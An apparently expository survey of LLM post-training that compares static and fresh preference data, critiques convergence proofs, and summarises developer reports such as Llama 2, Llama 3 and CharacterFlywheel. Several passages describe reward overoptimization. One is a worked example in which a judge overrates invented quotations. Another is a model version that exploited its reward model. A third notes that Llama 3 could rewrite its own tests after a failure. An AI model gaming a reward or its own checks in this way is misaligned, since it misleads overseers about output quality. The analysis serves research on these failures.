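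A small set of static data can be enough if the examples are good. *LIMA* (2023), the best-known example for instruction following, used SFT on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. Its hypothesis is that a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs and mainly has to learn the style of a helpful answer. Style targets need not go out of date as the policy improves, because a clear opening sentence and a direct answer are still good at the end of training. A short run on a small dataset also gives the policy little time to become better than its targets.

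*LIMA* shows that a small static dataset can be enough to train a capable assistant, though fresh responses might still help. Its argument is weaker for mathematics, where the policy has to find correct solutions as well as a suitable style.

The delta learning experiments, in which DPO on weak pairs improved a stronger model, make a better case. Geng and colleagues also ran DPO on the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, using pairs whose chosen responses came from a 3B Qwen model. The resulting model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tülu 3 DPO model, which was trained on much better responses. It is surprising that training on weak pairs matched the official model, but the lead is too small to show that weak data is better.

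Tülu's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 5.5 points even when the chosen responses came from a 3B Llama model that was worse than Tülu at school mathematics.

#### Why the contrast can matter more than the quality

A simplified policy shows how this is possible. Suppose each response $y$ has a list of features $\phi(y)$, such as the number of correct facts and the number of filler sentences, and the policy gives it a probability proportional to $\exp(\theta \cdot \phi(y))$. The gradient of its log-probability is

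$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \phi(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\phi]$$

where the last term is the policy's current average. SFT moves the parameters in this direction, so its effect depends on how the stored response compares with what the policy writes. DPO subtracts the same expression for the rejected response. The policy's average cancels, leaving an update proportional to

$$\phi(y_c) - \phi(y_r)$$

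Suppose the policy's explanations of why the sky is blue average four facts and one filler sentence. The chosen response has three facts and the rejected response has one, and both have two filler sentences.

- SFT on the chosen response moves the policy in the direction $(3,2)-(4,1) = (-1,+1)$, towards fewer facts and more filler.
- DPO moves it in the direction $(3,2)-(1,2) = (+2,0)$, towards more facts.

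A model could learn less from a pair of excellent responses. If both had five facts and only one had a filler sentence, DPO would train the model to avoid filler but teach it nothing about facts.

The features of real language models are not so separate. Making one response more probable than another can also change the probabilities of many other responses, and the pair does not determine which ones. Morimura and colleagues' warning about low-quality chosen responses therefore still applies. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, also cite a 2025 study that stresses the quality and coverage of preferred responses.

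The 2024 experiments with a golden preference model show that offline training needs more than good responses or a wide contrast between them. Offline training on pairs from the final online policy barely improved the starting policy, even though both responses were good. Pairing a response from step 800 with one from step 4,000 widened the contrast but did not help much either. Pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked considerably better. Tang and colleagues conclude that static data is most useful when it is close to what the policy initially writes.

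That fits the reweighting experiments with WPO, in which it mattered more for the rejected response to be likely under the policy than for the chosen one to be. It is harder to reconcile with delta learning, where neither response came from the policy. Perhaps the weak models' responses were still fairly likely under Tülu, whereas after 4,000 updates the online policy's responses had become very unlikely under the starting policy. Measuring each response's probability under the starting policy would test this.

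### Choosing which fresh pairs to label

Online training may produce more response pairs than a developer can label. Sixteen responses to one prompt form 120 pairs. Active selection is meant to pick only the most informative pairs for labeling, and the obvious baseline is random selection.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares random and active selection in online DPO, using the same prompts, number of labels and number of updates. The active method first picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference between the policy's implicit rewards. The comparison covers four models with up to 7B parameters, trained on harmlessness, helpfulness or general instructions, with several judges and three random seeds per setting.

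Active selection had the higher average win rate in only 10 of 27 settings. In five of those, its lead was at most three points. The other five were settings in which random selection had very uneven results, with at least one seed apparently going badly wrong. Random selection often won clearly. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and general instructions as the task, the results were:

| Judge | Random selection | Active selection |
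|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

A 50% win rate means no improvement over the SFT model, so active selection eliminated the benefit of training with two of these judges and most of it with GPT-5-mini.

One possible reason is that the method, unlike random selection, concentrates on pairs where the policy already strongly prefers one response. DPO changes the policy little on such a pair unless the judge prefers the other response, and some of those judgments will be mistakes.

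Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may still prevent collapses. In a harmlessness experiment with Gemma-2B and a safety reward model, accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points on average after random selection and hardly changed after active selection. But in an experiment on general instructions with Llama-3.2-3B and a weak reward model, accuracy fell by 9.4 points after active selection and rose by 1.1 after random selection.

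These collapses also show why a matched comparison needs an outside measure of quality. In one Gemma run, all 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500, yet the win rate had risen above 70%.

Each cycle of choosing and training took 181 seconds with active selection, compared with 9 for random selection. The extra time is hard to justify with an automatic judge but would matter much less with human judges, since 64 comparisons at a minute each take more than an hour. Active selection also rarely produced a better model, which is a stronger objection than the extra time.

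Only one active method was tested, however, and a better criterion may exist. Han and colleagues choose all their pairs before training begins. They sample a large pool of responses from the starting policy, then divide the available labels among all prompts at once, according to how much each comparison should improve the final policy. They report that this consistently used labels more efficiently than common selection rules, including in DPO experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's HH data. Their setting is offline, so every label has to stay useful for the whole run. A poor choice in one batch matters less in online training, which replaces its pairs frequently.

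### What fresh data costs

Suppose a training run makes 1,000 updates with 64 prompts each, drawn from a dataset of 6,400 prompts, so it goes through the dataset ten times. Each time the generator answers a prompt, it writes four responses, and a reward model scores each one.

| | Static | Semi-online, $s = 100$ | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of the generator | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Responses generated | 25,600 | 256,000 | 256,000 |
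| Responses scored | 25,600 | 256,000 | 256,000 |
| Policy updates | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Static training needs a tenth as many responses as the other two methods because it reuses them. If the dataset had 64,000 prompts and training went through it once, all three methods would generate and score 256,000 responses. Static data saves money only when training reuses it or someone else has already paid for it.

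Semi-online training generates as many responses as online training, but it can generate and train at the same time. Suppose generating and scoring one batch takes 20 seconds, an update takes 10 seconds, and copying the parameters to the generator takes 2 seconds.

- Static training spends 2,000 seconds on generation and 10,000 on updates, or about 3.3 hours.
- Online training has to wait for each batch before it can update, and for each update before it can generate again. This takes about 32 seconds per update, or 8.9 hours in total.
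- Semi-online training can generate the next batch during the current update. Generation is now the slower part, so the run takes about 20 seconds per update, or 5.6 hours.

Adding machines helps semi-online training most, because all 100 batches needed between two synchronisations can be generated in parallel. If generation were twice as fast, the semi-online run would take about 2.8 hours and the online run about 6.1 hours.

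If people labeled the data, making one comparison per prompt at a minute each, static training would need 107 hours of their time, and periodically refreshed or online training would need 1,067. Online training would also have to stop after every update to wait for labels. Periodically refreshed training with $s = 100$ would stop only ten times, which is why human feedback usually comes in rounds.

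These counts allow a stricter test of fresh data. A static run that generated 256,000 responses could sample 40 per prompt from the starting policy and build its pairs from the best and worst of them. If online training still performed better, the number of responses or judgements could not explain the advantage.

### Fresh responses or revised labels?

New responses and new labels are easy to confuse because a stored response can change from chosen to rejected, as in DNPO, even if the judge's assessment of it stays the same.

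The comparisons differ in what else they change:

| Comparison | What differs between the runs |
|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, original and shuffled order | When the policy sees each pair |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, user requests | Age of the responses and possibly the number of different pairs |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics | Age of the responses and the reference model |
| Sun and colleagues | Age of the responses and who wrote them |
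| Geng and colleagues, weak pairs and Tülu's data | Who wrote the responses and how good they are |
| Oh and colleagues | Which fresh pairs receive labels |

Lanchantin et al. and Sun et al. both kept the judge fixed throughout training when they compared fresh and static data. The gains from fresh data therefore came from new responses and new pairings, not from an improving judge.

Many practical systems change several parts of training at once. *SVSR* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses semi-online DPO to teach a vision-language model to check its own reasoning. The model's average score rose from 59.8 to 62.5 in that stage, but the stage also added outside preference data and a stronger teacher model that ranked the responses. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement. Iterative Label Refinement has a similar problem because it both replaces responses and restarts the model.

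Four runs from the same starting model would separate the effect of fresh responses from the effect of updated labels. The first would use the stored responses with their existing labels. The second would use the same responses, relabelled by an updated judge. The third would use fresh responses labelled by the original judge, and the fourth would use fresh responses labelled by the updated judge. The second run would add the least computation because it requires no new generation, and comparing it with the first would show what revised labels contribute on their own.

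## Mathematical results on convergence and their assumptions

For some methods that revise targets, theorems guarantee that training will approach an ideal model or can withstand a certain share of wrong labels. Unlike an experiment, which tests a method on particular models and data, a theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions. The value of these guarantees therefore depends on whether a language model can meet those assumptions.

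### A reliable region that grows

The theorem for Progressive Label Enhancement (PLE) adapts an earlier one about classifying images that each have several candidate labels, only one of which is true. Xu and colleagues start from the clearest images, where the true label is much more probable than the next most probable label. The difference between these two probabilities is the image's margin. If a photograph shows a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.05, its margin is 0.85. All images with a margin of at least $e$ form a level set, which is pure if the classifier labels them all correctly.

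The proof enlarges a pure set step by step. Lowering $e$ slightly adds a thin band of less clear images. The classifier is right about everything above the band, so mistakes are rare among all images at least this clear. The central assumption says that when such mistakes are rare, the classifier's probabilities are nearly correct, to within $\epsilon/2$ for some small number $\epsilon$. Errors of that size cannot reverse a margin larger than $\epsilon$, so the classifier is right about the band too, and the method can remove wrong candidates there. The process repeats until $e$ reaches $\epsilon$. Images with smaller margins get no guarantee, but there are few of them:

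$$P(\text{classifier agrees with the best possible one}) \ge 1 - c^{*}\epsilon$$

The constant $c^{*}$ limits how tightly the margins cluster. If the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $c^{*}$ is about 1, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 guarantees agreement on at least 95% of images.

In classification, the central assumption is reasonable. A flexible classifier trained with a standard loss on unlimited, correctly labelled data recovers the true class probabilities, so its remaining error should depend on the wrong labels. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method departs from the theory by reusing the same dataset in every round.

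### The same argument for PLE

Liu and colleagues replace the classifier with the policy and the margin with the score gap $g(x)$ between the principled and the plain response. The level set is now

$$L(e) = \{x : g(x) \ge e\}$$

and it is pure if $\pi(y^{p} \mid x) > \pi(y \mid x)$ for every prompt in it. In a pure set, the policy and the reward model rank every pair the same way. The lemma says that the threshold can fall from $e$ to $e_{\text{new}}$ in one round, with the set still pure and

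$$s^{p} - e_{\text{new}} \ge \left(1 + \frac{\epsilon}{6al}\right)(s^{p} - e)$$

where $s^{p}$ is the principled response's score, $l$ measures how unevenly the gaps are distributed, and $a$ is a constant from the central assumption. If $s^{p}$ is 0.9, $a$ is 0.5, $l$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the distance between score and threshold grows by 1.7% per round. The threshold then takes up to 33 rounds to fall from 0.4 to 0.05.

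The theorem also requires a starting threshold of at least $(a+\epsilon/6)/(1+a)$, or 0.34 in this example. PLE starts at 0.2, which is high enough only if $a$ is below about 0.24, but Liu and colleagues do not estimate $a$.

The proof also ties the size of each step to an individual prompt's score, although all prompts share one threshold. With the same constants and a threshold of 0.2, a prompt with $s^{p} = 0.9$ requires a drop of 0.012 to 0.023, while one with $s^{p} = 0.3$ requires a drop of 0.0017 to 0.0033, so no single drop satisfies both. The image theorem has the same problem, with label probabilities in place of scores.

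### The final bound

The preprint's main theorem compares the trained policy with $\pi^{*}$, the policy that earns the highest expected reward:

$$P\left(|\pi(y \mid x) - \pi^{*}(y \mid x)| > \frac{\epsilon}{2}\right) \le 1 - c_{*}\epsilon$$

Here $c_{*}$ is a lower limit on the density of the gaps. If the gaps spread evenly between 0 and 1, $c_{*}$ is about 1, and when $\epsilon$ is 0.05 the policy is far from optimal in at most 95% of cases. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.01 raises this limit to 99%. The image theorem instead limits such cases to $c^{*}\epsilon$, which is 5% and 1% for the same values of $\epsilon$.

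This error, which looks like a misprint, comes from the proof. The earlier steps show that the policy is close to optimal where the gap is *above* the final threshold, but the last step equates "close to optimal" with a gap *below* it. This step is correct in Xu and colleagues' proof.

Copying their version would still not be enough. An image's margin is never negative if the true label is the most probable one, but a score gap is negative whenever the rules make a response worse. Those prompts are never in the reliable region, so the corrected bound is

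$$P(\text{far from optimal}) \le P(g < 0) + c^{*}\epsilon$$

If the gaps are spread evenly from −0.25 to 0.75, the limit is 30% when $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and cannot fall below 25% however small $\epsilon$ becomes.

### Does a correct ranking make a policy optimal?

Even the corrected bound depends on the central assumption, which for PLE reads

$$|\pi(y \mid x) - \pi^{*}(y \mid x)| \le a\,D(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{6}$$

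where $D(x)$ is the share of pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, among prompts with a larger score gap than $x$. The left side is the distance from the optimal policy, the quantity that the theorem is supposed to control. The assumption therefore supplies the hardest part of the conclusion, that a policy which ranks pairs correctly must be nearly optimal.

The assumption fails in a small example. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the policy gives the better one a probability of 0.51 and the worse one 0.49. If the policy also ranks all other pairs correctly, $D(x)$ is zero. The optimal policy always writes the better response, so the distance between the two policies is 0.49. The assumption allows a distance of at most $\epsilon/6$, which is less than 0.17 because $\epsilon$ must be below 1.

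Real prompts have far more than two possible responses, but PLE ranks only the two that the policy wrote. If these are worth 0.6 and 0.4, even a perfect ranking gives no information about an unwritten response worth 0.9. A classifier avoids this problem because it gives a probability to every class on a short list.

The proof also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the optimal policy gives each response a probability equal to its reward. Two responses with rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 would then have a total probability of 1.4. The assumption also conflicts with the definition of $\pi^{*}$, since a policy that maximises expected reward gives no probability to second-best responses.

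#### Long responses

The tiny probabilities of long responses undermine the bound, as well as causing a problem for PLE's printed losses. Suppose the policy gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.5, so the whole response has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. If the optimal policy gives each token 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$. The optimal policy is more than $10^{25}$ times as likely to write the response, but the absolute difference is only 0.000027. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, any difference up to 0.025 counts as close. By this standard, almost any policy is close to almost any other on long responses, whether or not it was trained with PLE.

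Adding up the differences in probability over all responses would be a better measure. If two policies each choose evenly among a million responses, with none in common, their probabilities for any given response differ by at most one in a million, but they never produce the same response.

The lemma and the algorithm also use different rules to admit pairs to the ranking loss. The lemma requires the two responses' *probabilities* to differ by more than $e$, whereas PLE compares their reward scores. Because response probabilities are small, the lemma's rule would admit no pairs of 100-token responses at a threshold of 0.05 unless the policy assigned every token a probability of about 97%.

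Even with these problems fixed, the theorem would only show that PLE converges to the policy that is optimal under the reward model. If the reward model overrates invented quotations, that policy will invent them.

### Learning from correct labels on other problems

The theorem for Online Label Refinement (OLR) assumes that what the policy learns from correctly labelled problems also helps it with incorrectly labelled ones. For example, if training on 23 × 14 with the correct answer teaches the policy to carry digits properly, the policy may become more likely to answer 102 for 17 × 6, even though the stored answer is 92.

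Yang and colleagues express this as a coupling between problems. They multiply the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability on a correctly labelled problem by the same gradient on a mislabelled one. A positive product means that a step which helps the first also helps the second, and the theorem assumes an average of at least $\gamma > 0$. For each mislabelled problem, it then follows

$$L_t = \log \frac{\text{probability of the correct answer}}{\text{probability of the wrong label}}$$

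Early in training, apart from an error due to the limited number of samples,

$$L_t \ge L_0 + \eta t \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \gamma(1-\rho)G_c - \rho G_n$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ the number of steps, and $\rho$ the share of wrong labels. $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems. The correct answer gains ground when $\Delta$ is positive, which requires $\rho$ to be below the critical noise ratio:

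$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

Let $\gamma$ be 0.8 and both advantages 1, so that $\rho_c$ is 0.44. The policy starts with a probability of 0.5 for 102 and 0.25 for 92, or odds of 2 to 1. If the odds change at exactly the rate $\Delta$, they develop as follows:

| Share of wrong labels | $\Delta$ | Odds at $\eta t = 5$ | Odds at $\eta t = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.26 | 7.3 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
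| 50% | −0.10 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |

With half the labels wrong, 92 eventually overtakes 102. If OLR repairs a share $q$ of the wrong labels, the noise falls from $\rho$ to $\rho(1-q)$, so training can tolerate an original share of up to $\rho_c/(1-q)$. For example, when $q$ is 0.4, 50% noise becomes 30%, and the limit rises from 44% to 74%.

The theorem treats $G_c$ as constant, but it should shrink as the policy learns to solve the correctly labelled problems every time. If $G_c$ fell from 1 to 0.3 in the example, the critical ratio would drop from 0.44 to 0.19, and 30% noise would exceed it. This could explain why the mislabelled problems in Yang and colleagues' experiments improved at first and fell behind later, a pattern that a constant $\Delta$ cannot produce.

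Yang and colleagues also prove that wrong answers take over when the noise exceeds the critical ratio. In their experiments with active noise, GRPO still improved the model when 70% of the labels were wrong but made it worse when 90% were. If the critical ratio lies between those values, $\gamma G_c$ must be 2.3 to 9 times as large as $G_n$. They do not estimate either quantity, so the theorem is compatible with the result but could not have predicted it.

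Another version of the theorem includes the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. In this version, the penalty makes training less tolerant of noise when the reference favours the correct answer. This is probably a sign error, because the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference and so should protect the correct answer once wrong labels start to displace it. The experiments used a penalty weight of only 0.001, so the effect would be small in either direction.

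### The correct answer has to lead

The theorem requires the correct answer to start out more likely than the wrong label. Yang and colleagues support this by observing that the policy gives correct answers more often on correctly labelled problems than on mislabelled ones. This observation compares two groups of problems, but the requirement is about two answers to the same problem. The requirement fails whenever the label repeats the policy's most common mistake.

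Replacing labels requires an even stronger assumption, that the correct answer is more probable than every wrong answer and not only the stored one. Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 0.3 to the correct answer (102), 0.2 to the stored answer (92), and 0.5 to another wrong answer (97). The correct answer is more probable than the stored one, but the majority answer will usually be 97, so OLR may replace one wrong label with another.

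When the correct answer is the most likely one, the proof leaves out the chance that the majority vote is wrong, because that chance shrinks exponentially with more samples. But the experiments drew only eight samples. If the correct answer has a 60% chance on each sample and a single wrong answer has the other 40%, a vote over eight samples is right only about 71% of the time, counting half the ties as correct.

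The proof also leaves out correct labels that OLR replaces with wrong answers. If 10% of 800 problems have wrong labels and OLR selects 40% of the wrong labels and 40% of the right ones, it selects 32 wrong labels and 288 right ones. If 70% of the chosen answers are correct, OLR repairs about 22 labels and spoils about 86, raising the noise from 10% to 18%. At 95% accuracy, it repairs about 30 and spoils about 14, and the noise falls to 8%. OLR's measured accuracy was above 90%, much higher than that of a majority vote alone in the example. The proof cannot explain this higher accuracy because it does not use the rising share or the consistent majority that OLR requires before changing a label.

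The reward here is a match with the correct final answer, so the theorem does not establish whether the reasoning is sound or whether a person would find the solution helpful.

### When stored preferences cannot be enough

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, ask when a fixed set of preference pairs contains enough information to find the best policy. Their answer depends on coverage, which measures how well the responses in the dataset represent those that a trained policy might write. They take the dataset's responses to come from the reference policy. Global coverage means that a single constant $C$ satisfies

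$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every prompt, every response and every possible policy. Song and colleagues prove that offline methods such as DPO need this condition to be sure of reaching the optimal policy. For online reinforcement learning, a weaker condition is enough, in which the inequality holds only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference.

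The reason is easiest to see with three responses to one prompt, where the dataset compares only A and B. DPO's loss depends on the ratio between their probabilities, so it cannot tell these two policies apart:

| | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.666 | 0.333 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| Second policy | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.910 | 6.0 |

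Both policies make A twice as likely as B. The second nearly always produces C, which nobody has judged. An online method samples from the policy, so it would soon sample C and penalise it for being so unlikely under the reference.

Language models satisfy global coverage only with a $C$ too large to be useful. A policy could always write the same response, whichever one that is, so the reference has to give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens, so $C$ must be at least $10^{500}$. The weaker condition can also fail in practice. Song and colleagues show that limiting the KL divergence always bounds the ratio, but the bound can be as high as $\exp(\text{KL}/\pi(y \mid x))$. For a response that the policy writes 1% of the time and a divergence of 1, this is about $10^{43}$. Their guarantee for online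 training is therefore useful only if the actual ratio is much smaller, which they have to assume.

DPO may still work on a particular dataset even without a guarantee. The model uses the same parameters for all responses, so learning that A is better than B can also raise the probability of a better response that is absent from the data. Song and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, and argue that this decrease can be desirable when both are poor. The same effect may partly explain why pairs of weak responses improved stronger models in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

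The paper's method, HyPO, trains with DPO on the stored pairs and uses fresh responses only to estimate the KL penalty. It outperformed DPO at summarizing Reddit posts and on general chat benchmarks, so fresh responses can help even when nobody labels them. The analysis does not cover methods that collect new preference labels during training, such as online DPO.

This theorem is about the reward behind people's choices, whereas the theorem for PLE is only about a model's estimate of that reward. It assumes that such a reward exists, stays within fixed limits, and produces choices according to the Bradley–Terry model. The first assumption fails if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no reward function can represent those preferences.

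### Repeated training on selected outputs

Some image generators show four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. If the enlarged pictures end up in the next model's training data, the users' choices shape that model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this loop. RAFT uses a similar loop for text.

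In each round, the model $p_t$ generates $K$ outputs, and someone picks output $x$ with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is the reward. The next model learns to imitate the selected outputs. When $K$ is very large, the result is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

After $t$ rounds, the original probabilities have been multiplied by $e^{t\,r(x)}$ and rescaled. The resulting distribution is exactly the solution of RLHF with penalty strength $\beta = 1/t$, so each additional round of selection has the same effect as weakening the penalty. With a small $K$, the model changes more slowly, because no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of $K$ in one round.

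Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round, by an amount that depends on how much $e^{r}$ varies among the outputs. Eventually only the outputs with the highest reward remain, so the model loses its variety. Its outputs are never better than the best one the first model could produce.

The proof works for any bounded reward, including a mistaken one. Suppose a model writes four kinds of explanation of why the sky is blue. Three have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 that match their true quality. The fourth contains an invented quotation and is worth 0, but the judge gives it 3. With a very large $K$, the formula gives:

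| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor explanation (reward 0) | 60% | 26% | 5% | 0% |
| Fair explanation (reward 1) | 30% | 36% | 19% | 0% |
| Good explanation (reward 2) | 9% | 29% | 42% | 6% |
| Invented quotation (reward 3) | 1% | 9% | 34% | 94% |
| Average reward | 0.51 | 1.20 | 2.05 | 2.94 |
| Average true quality | 0.48 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.12 |

The reward keeps rising, as the theorem promises, while true quality peaks in the second round and then collapses, the usual course of overoptimization.

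Mixing original data into every round limits the damage. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model then stays within a bounded KL divergence of the ideal distribution for the mixture without selection, and that its average $e^r$ remains above the starting level. If half of each round's data in the example came from the first model, the invented quotations would level off at about 44% instead of reaching 94%, but the average true quality would still fall from 0.48 to 0.31.

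The theorem also assumes that the model can represent any distribution and fits the selected data perfectly. Real models generalise, so they might produce outputs better than any in the first round, or spread a mistake to outputs that nobody selected.

The result assumes that everyone who selects the data has the same preferences, represented by a single reward. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) considers people with different preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested the effect of deliberately bad selection by repeatedly retraining an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With honest selection, the model produced more and more aeroplanes, the most preferred class. With hostile selection, adding real pictures brought the outputs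 closer to the real data, but a limited number was not enough to defend against the attack.

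## What developers report about released models

Developers of released models use many of the methods from the earlier experiments, often several at once. Their technical reports describe which targets they revise, how often, and who or what judges them. Few of the reports include controlled comparisons, so they are better evidence of which methods developers use than of how well those methods work.

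### Llama 2: new comparisons every week

Meta's researchers saw their first training targets go out of date early on. They had paid annotators to write responses for SFT, but stopped after 27,540. In a manual check of 180 examples, the SFT model's own responses were often about as good as the human ones. They then had annotators spend more of their time comparing responses, in a cycle that *Llama 2* (2023) describes:

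1. Annotators write a prompt, choose between responses from two variants of the model, and rate how much better the chosen one is.
2. Two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, train on all the comparisons so far, together with public preference data.
3. The latest model writes several responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring one becomes the new SFT target.
4. Fine-tuning on these targets produces the next version, and annotators compare its responses in turn.

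The researchers collected about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. Before training each new version, they collected comparisons of the latest model's responses because they expected the reward models to lose accuracy quickly on unfamiliar responses. They trained five versions this way and added PPO for the last one.

Up to the third version, the new targets came only from the previous version's responses. The third version was better overall but worse at some tasks, such as writing poems that rhyme. The researchers then began to include the best responses from all earlier versions. They say this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures. The fix resembles the one in Ferbach and colleagues' theorem, where mixing older data into each round limits how far the model can drift.

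The final Llama 2 model's lead over ChatGPT depended on the judge. GPT-4 preferred Llama 2 in more than 60% of comparisons. On a different set of prompts, human raters preferred it in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, so it won about 53% of the comparisons that had a winner.

### Llama 3: edited responses and stricter checks

Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, the latest model generated 10 to 30 responses to every prompt, and a reward model selected the best one for SFT, which was followed by DPO. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the reward model was trained on all the preference data collected so far, while DPO used mainly the latest batches. This makes sense because a reward model benefits from training on many kinds of responses, whereas DPO works best on responses that the current model might generate.

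Both models were trained only on pairs where annotators had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". Llama 2's results suggest a reason, since its helpfulness reward model matched annotators' preferences on 81% of the pairs with the largest difference in quality, but on only 55% of those with the smallest.

Annotators also improved some of the responses they had chosen, by editing them or giving the model feedback. Each of these prompts then had three responses, ranked from best to worst: edited, chosen and rejected. Suppose two explanations of why the sky is blue are rated 6 and 4, and an annotator improves the better one to 8. The explanation rated 6 is now the better response when paired with the 4 and the worse one when paired with the 8. Editing can produce a target better than any of the sampled responses, which choosing among them cannot do.

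Training the largest Llama 3 model (405B parameters) on its own unchecked programming solutions did not improve it and sometimes made it worse. The 8B and 70B models improved when trained on data from a larger model. For the 405B model, the developers therefore added automatic checks. The model wrote a solution and tests for it, ran them, and used any error messages to try again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. Passing does not prove that a solution is correct, though, because the model wrote the tests and could change them after a failure.

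Researchers used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade programming responses for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks. This stricter filter initially lowered benchmark scores because it removed too many difficult problems. The researchers then revised responses to some of the hardest problems until the responses passed, which restored performance. Dropping every failed response, as filtered DPO does with pairs, would have lost the problems the model most needed training on.

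### A chat product with 15 versions

Meta used a similar cycle for the AI characters people can talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 model versions, all based on Llama 3.1 and developed between January 2024 and April 2025.

Most of the new prompts come from users' conversations with the current version. Annotators compare possible replies and rewrite poor ones, and the developers train new reward models on the annotators' choices. They then rebuild part of the SFT data by sampling new replies and keeping the best one for each prompt if its score is high enough. They restart training from Llama 3.1 70B, with SFT, a small amount of DPO and then online reinforcement learning. Finally, a random group of users tries the new version for a week.

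Nie and colleagues tested each reward model on comparisons collected before and after its training, a rare measurement of how a reward model's accuracy changes in a product that people use. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model agreed with the annotators. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model's latest data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
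|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Every reward model did much worse on batches it had not trained on. On a separate set of comparisons from live chats, the September model's accuracy dropped from 60.8% in its own batch to 50.3% in the next.

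Changes in the policy may not be the only cause. The September model lost 15 points within a month and almost nothing after that, whereas one would expect a steady decline if only the policy had changed. The batches may also have differed in their mix of prompts and responses, and some of the annotators' questions changed over time. Whatever the cause, a developer who kept the September model would have had a poor judge by October.

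Some of the disagreement also came from the annotators. In another experiment, three people labelled each pair. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% when measured against one randomly chosen annotator's labels, and from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three agreed. Testing only against one annotator's labels would have hidden most of the improvement.

#### When the reward model was too pleased

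One reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50% to 65%. Another, which scored replies to prompts from internal testers, rated them higher only 43.7% of the time. User behavior was more consistent with the second result. The share of people who used the characters hardly changed, and active users' engagement with them fell by 2.9%. The twelfth version also used far more emoji.

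Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the first reward model. They now aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60% and treat a rate above 65%, or a large disagreement between the two reward models, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within these limits and increased engagement again. The exact limits are based on a single clear failure, but checking a second judge would be sensible anyway.

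#### Old conversations as prompts

Nie and colleagues also ran a fairly well-controlled test of whether recent data helps. They trained two copies of the same checkpoint with reinforcement learning, one on conversations with the latest version of the model and the other on conversations with earlier versions. Each copy wrote new replies during training, so only the prompts differed. The copy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% higher engagement among active users and a 1.6% larger share of people using it.

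A chat prompt includes the model's earlier replies, so it can go out of date just as a stored response can. A policy trained on old conversations learns to continue from replies it would no longer give.

These tests measure engagement, and a reply can keep someone talking without being true or good for them. The cycle also weakened performance on other tasks. The seventh version scored 50.5% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 68.0% for Meta's own 70B Llama 3 model.

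### Olmo 3: fixed preferences, then fresh solutions

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a simpler approach. Its preference pairs follow the delta learning recipe of Geng and colleagues and stay fixed during training. The model trains on them with DPO, then with RLVR.

In tests on a 7B model, the average score on ten benchmarks was 72.9 after DPO and 74.1 after 1,000 further steps of RLVR. Running DPO before RLVR worked better overall than going straight from SFT to RLVR. On benchmarks that RLVR did not improve, such as AlpacaEval, the model trained with DPO often started ahead and kept its lead. Static preference data can therefore still be useful when a later stage generates fresh responses.

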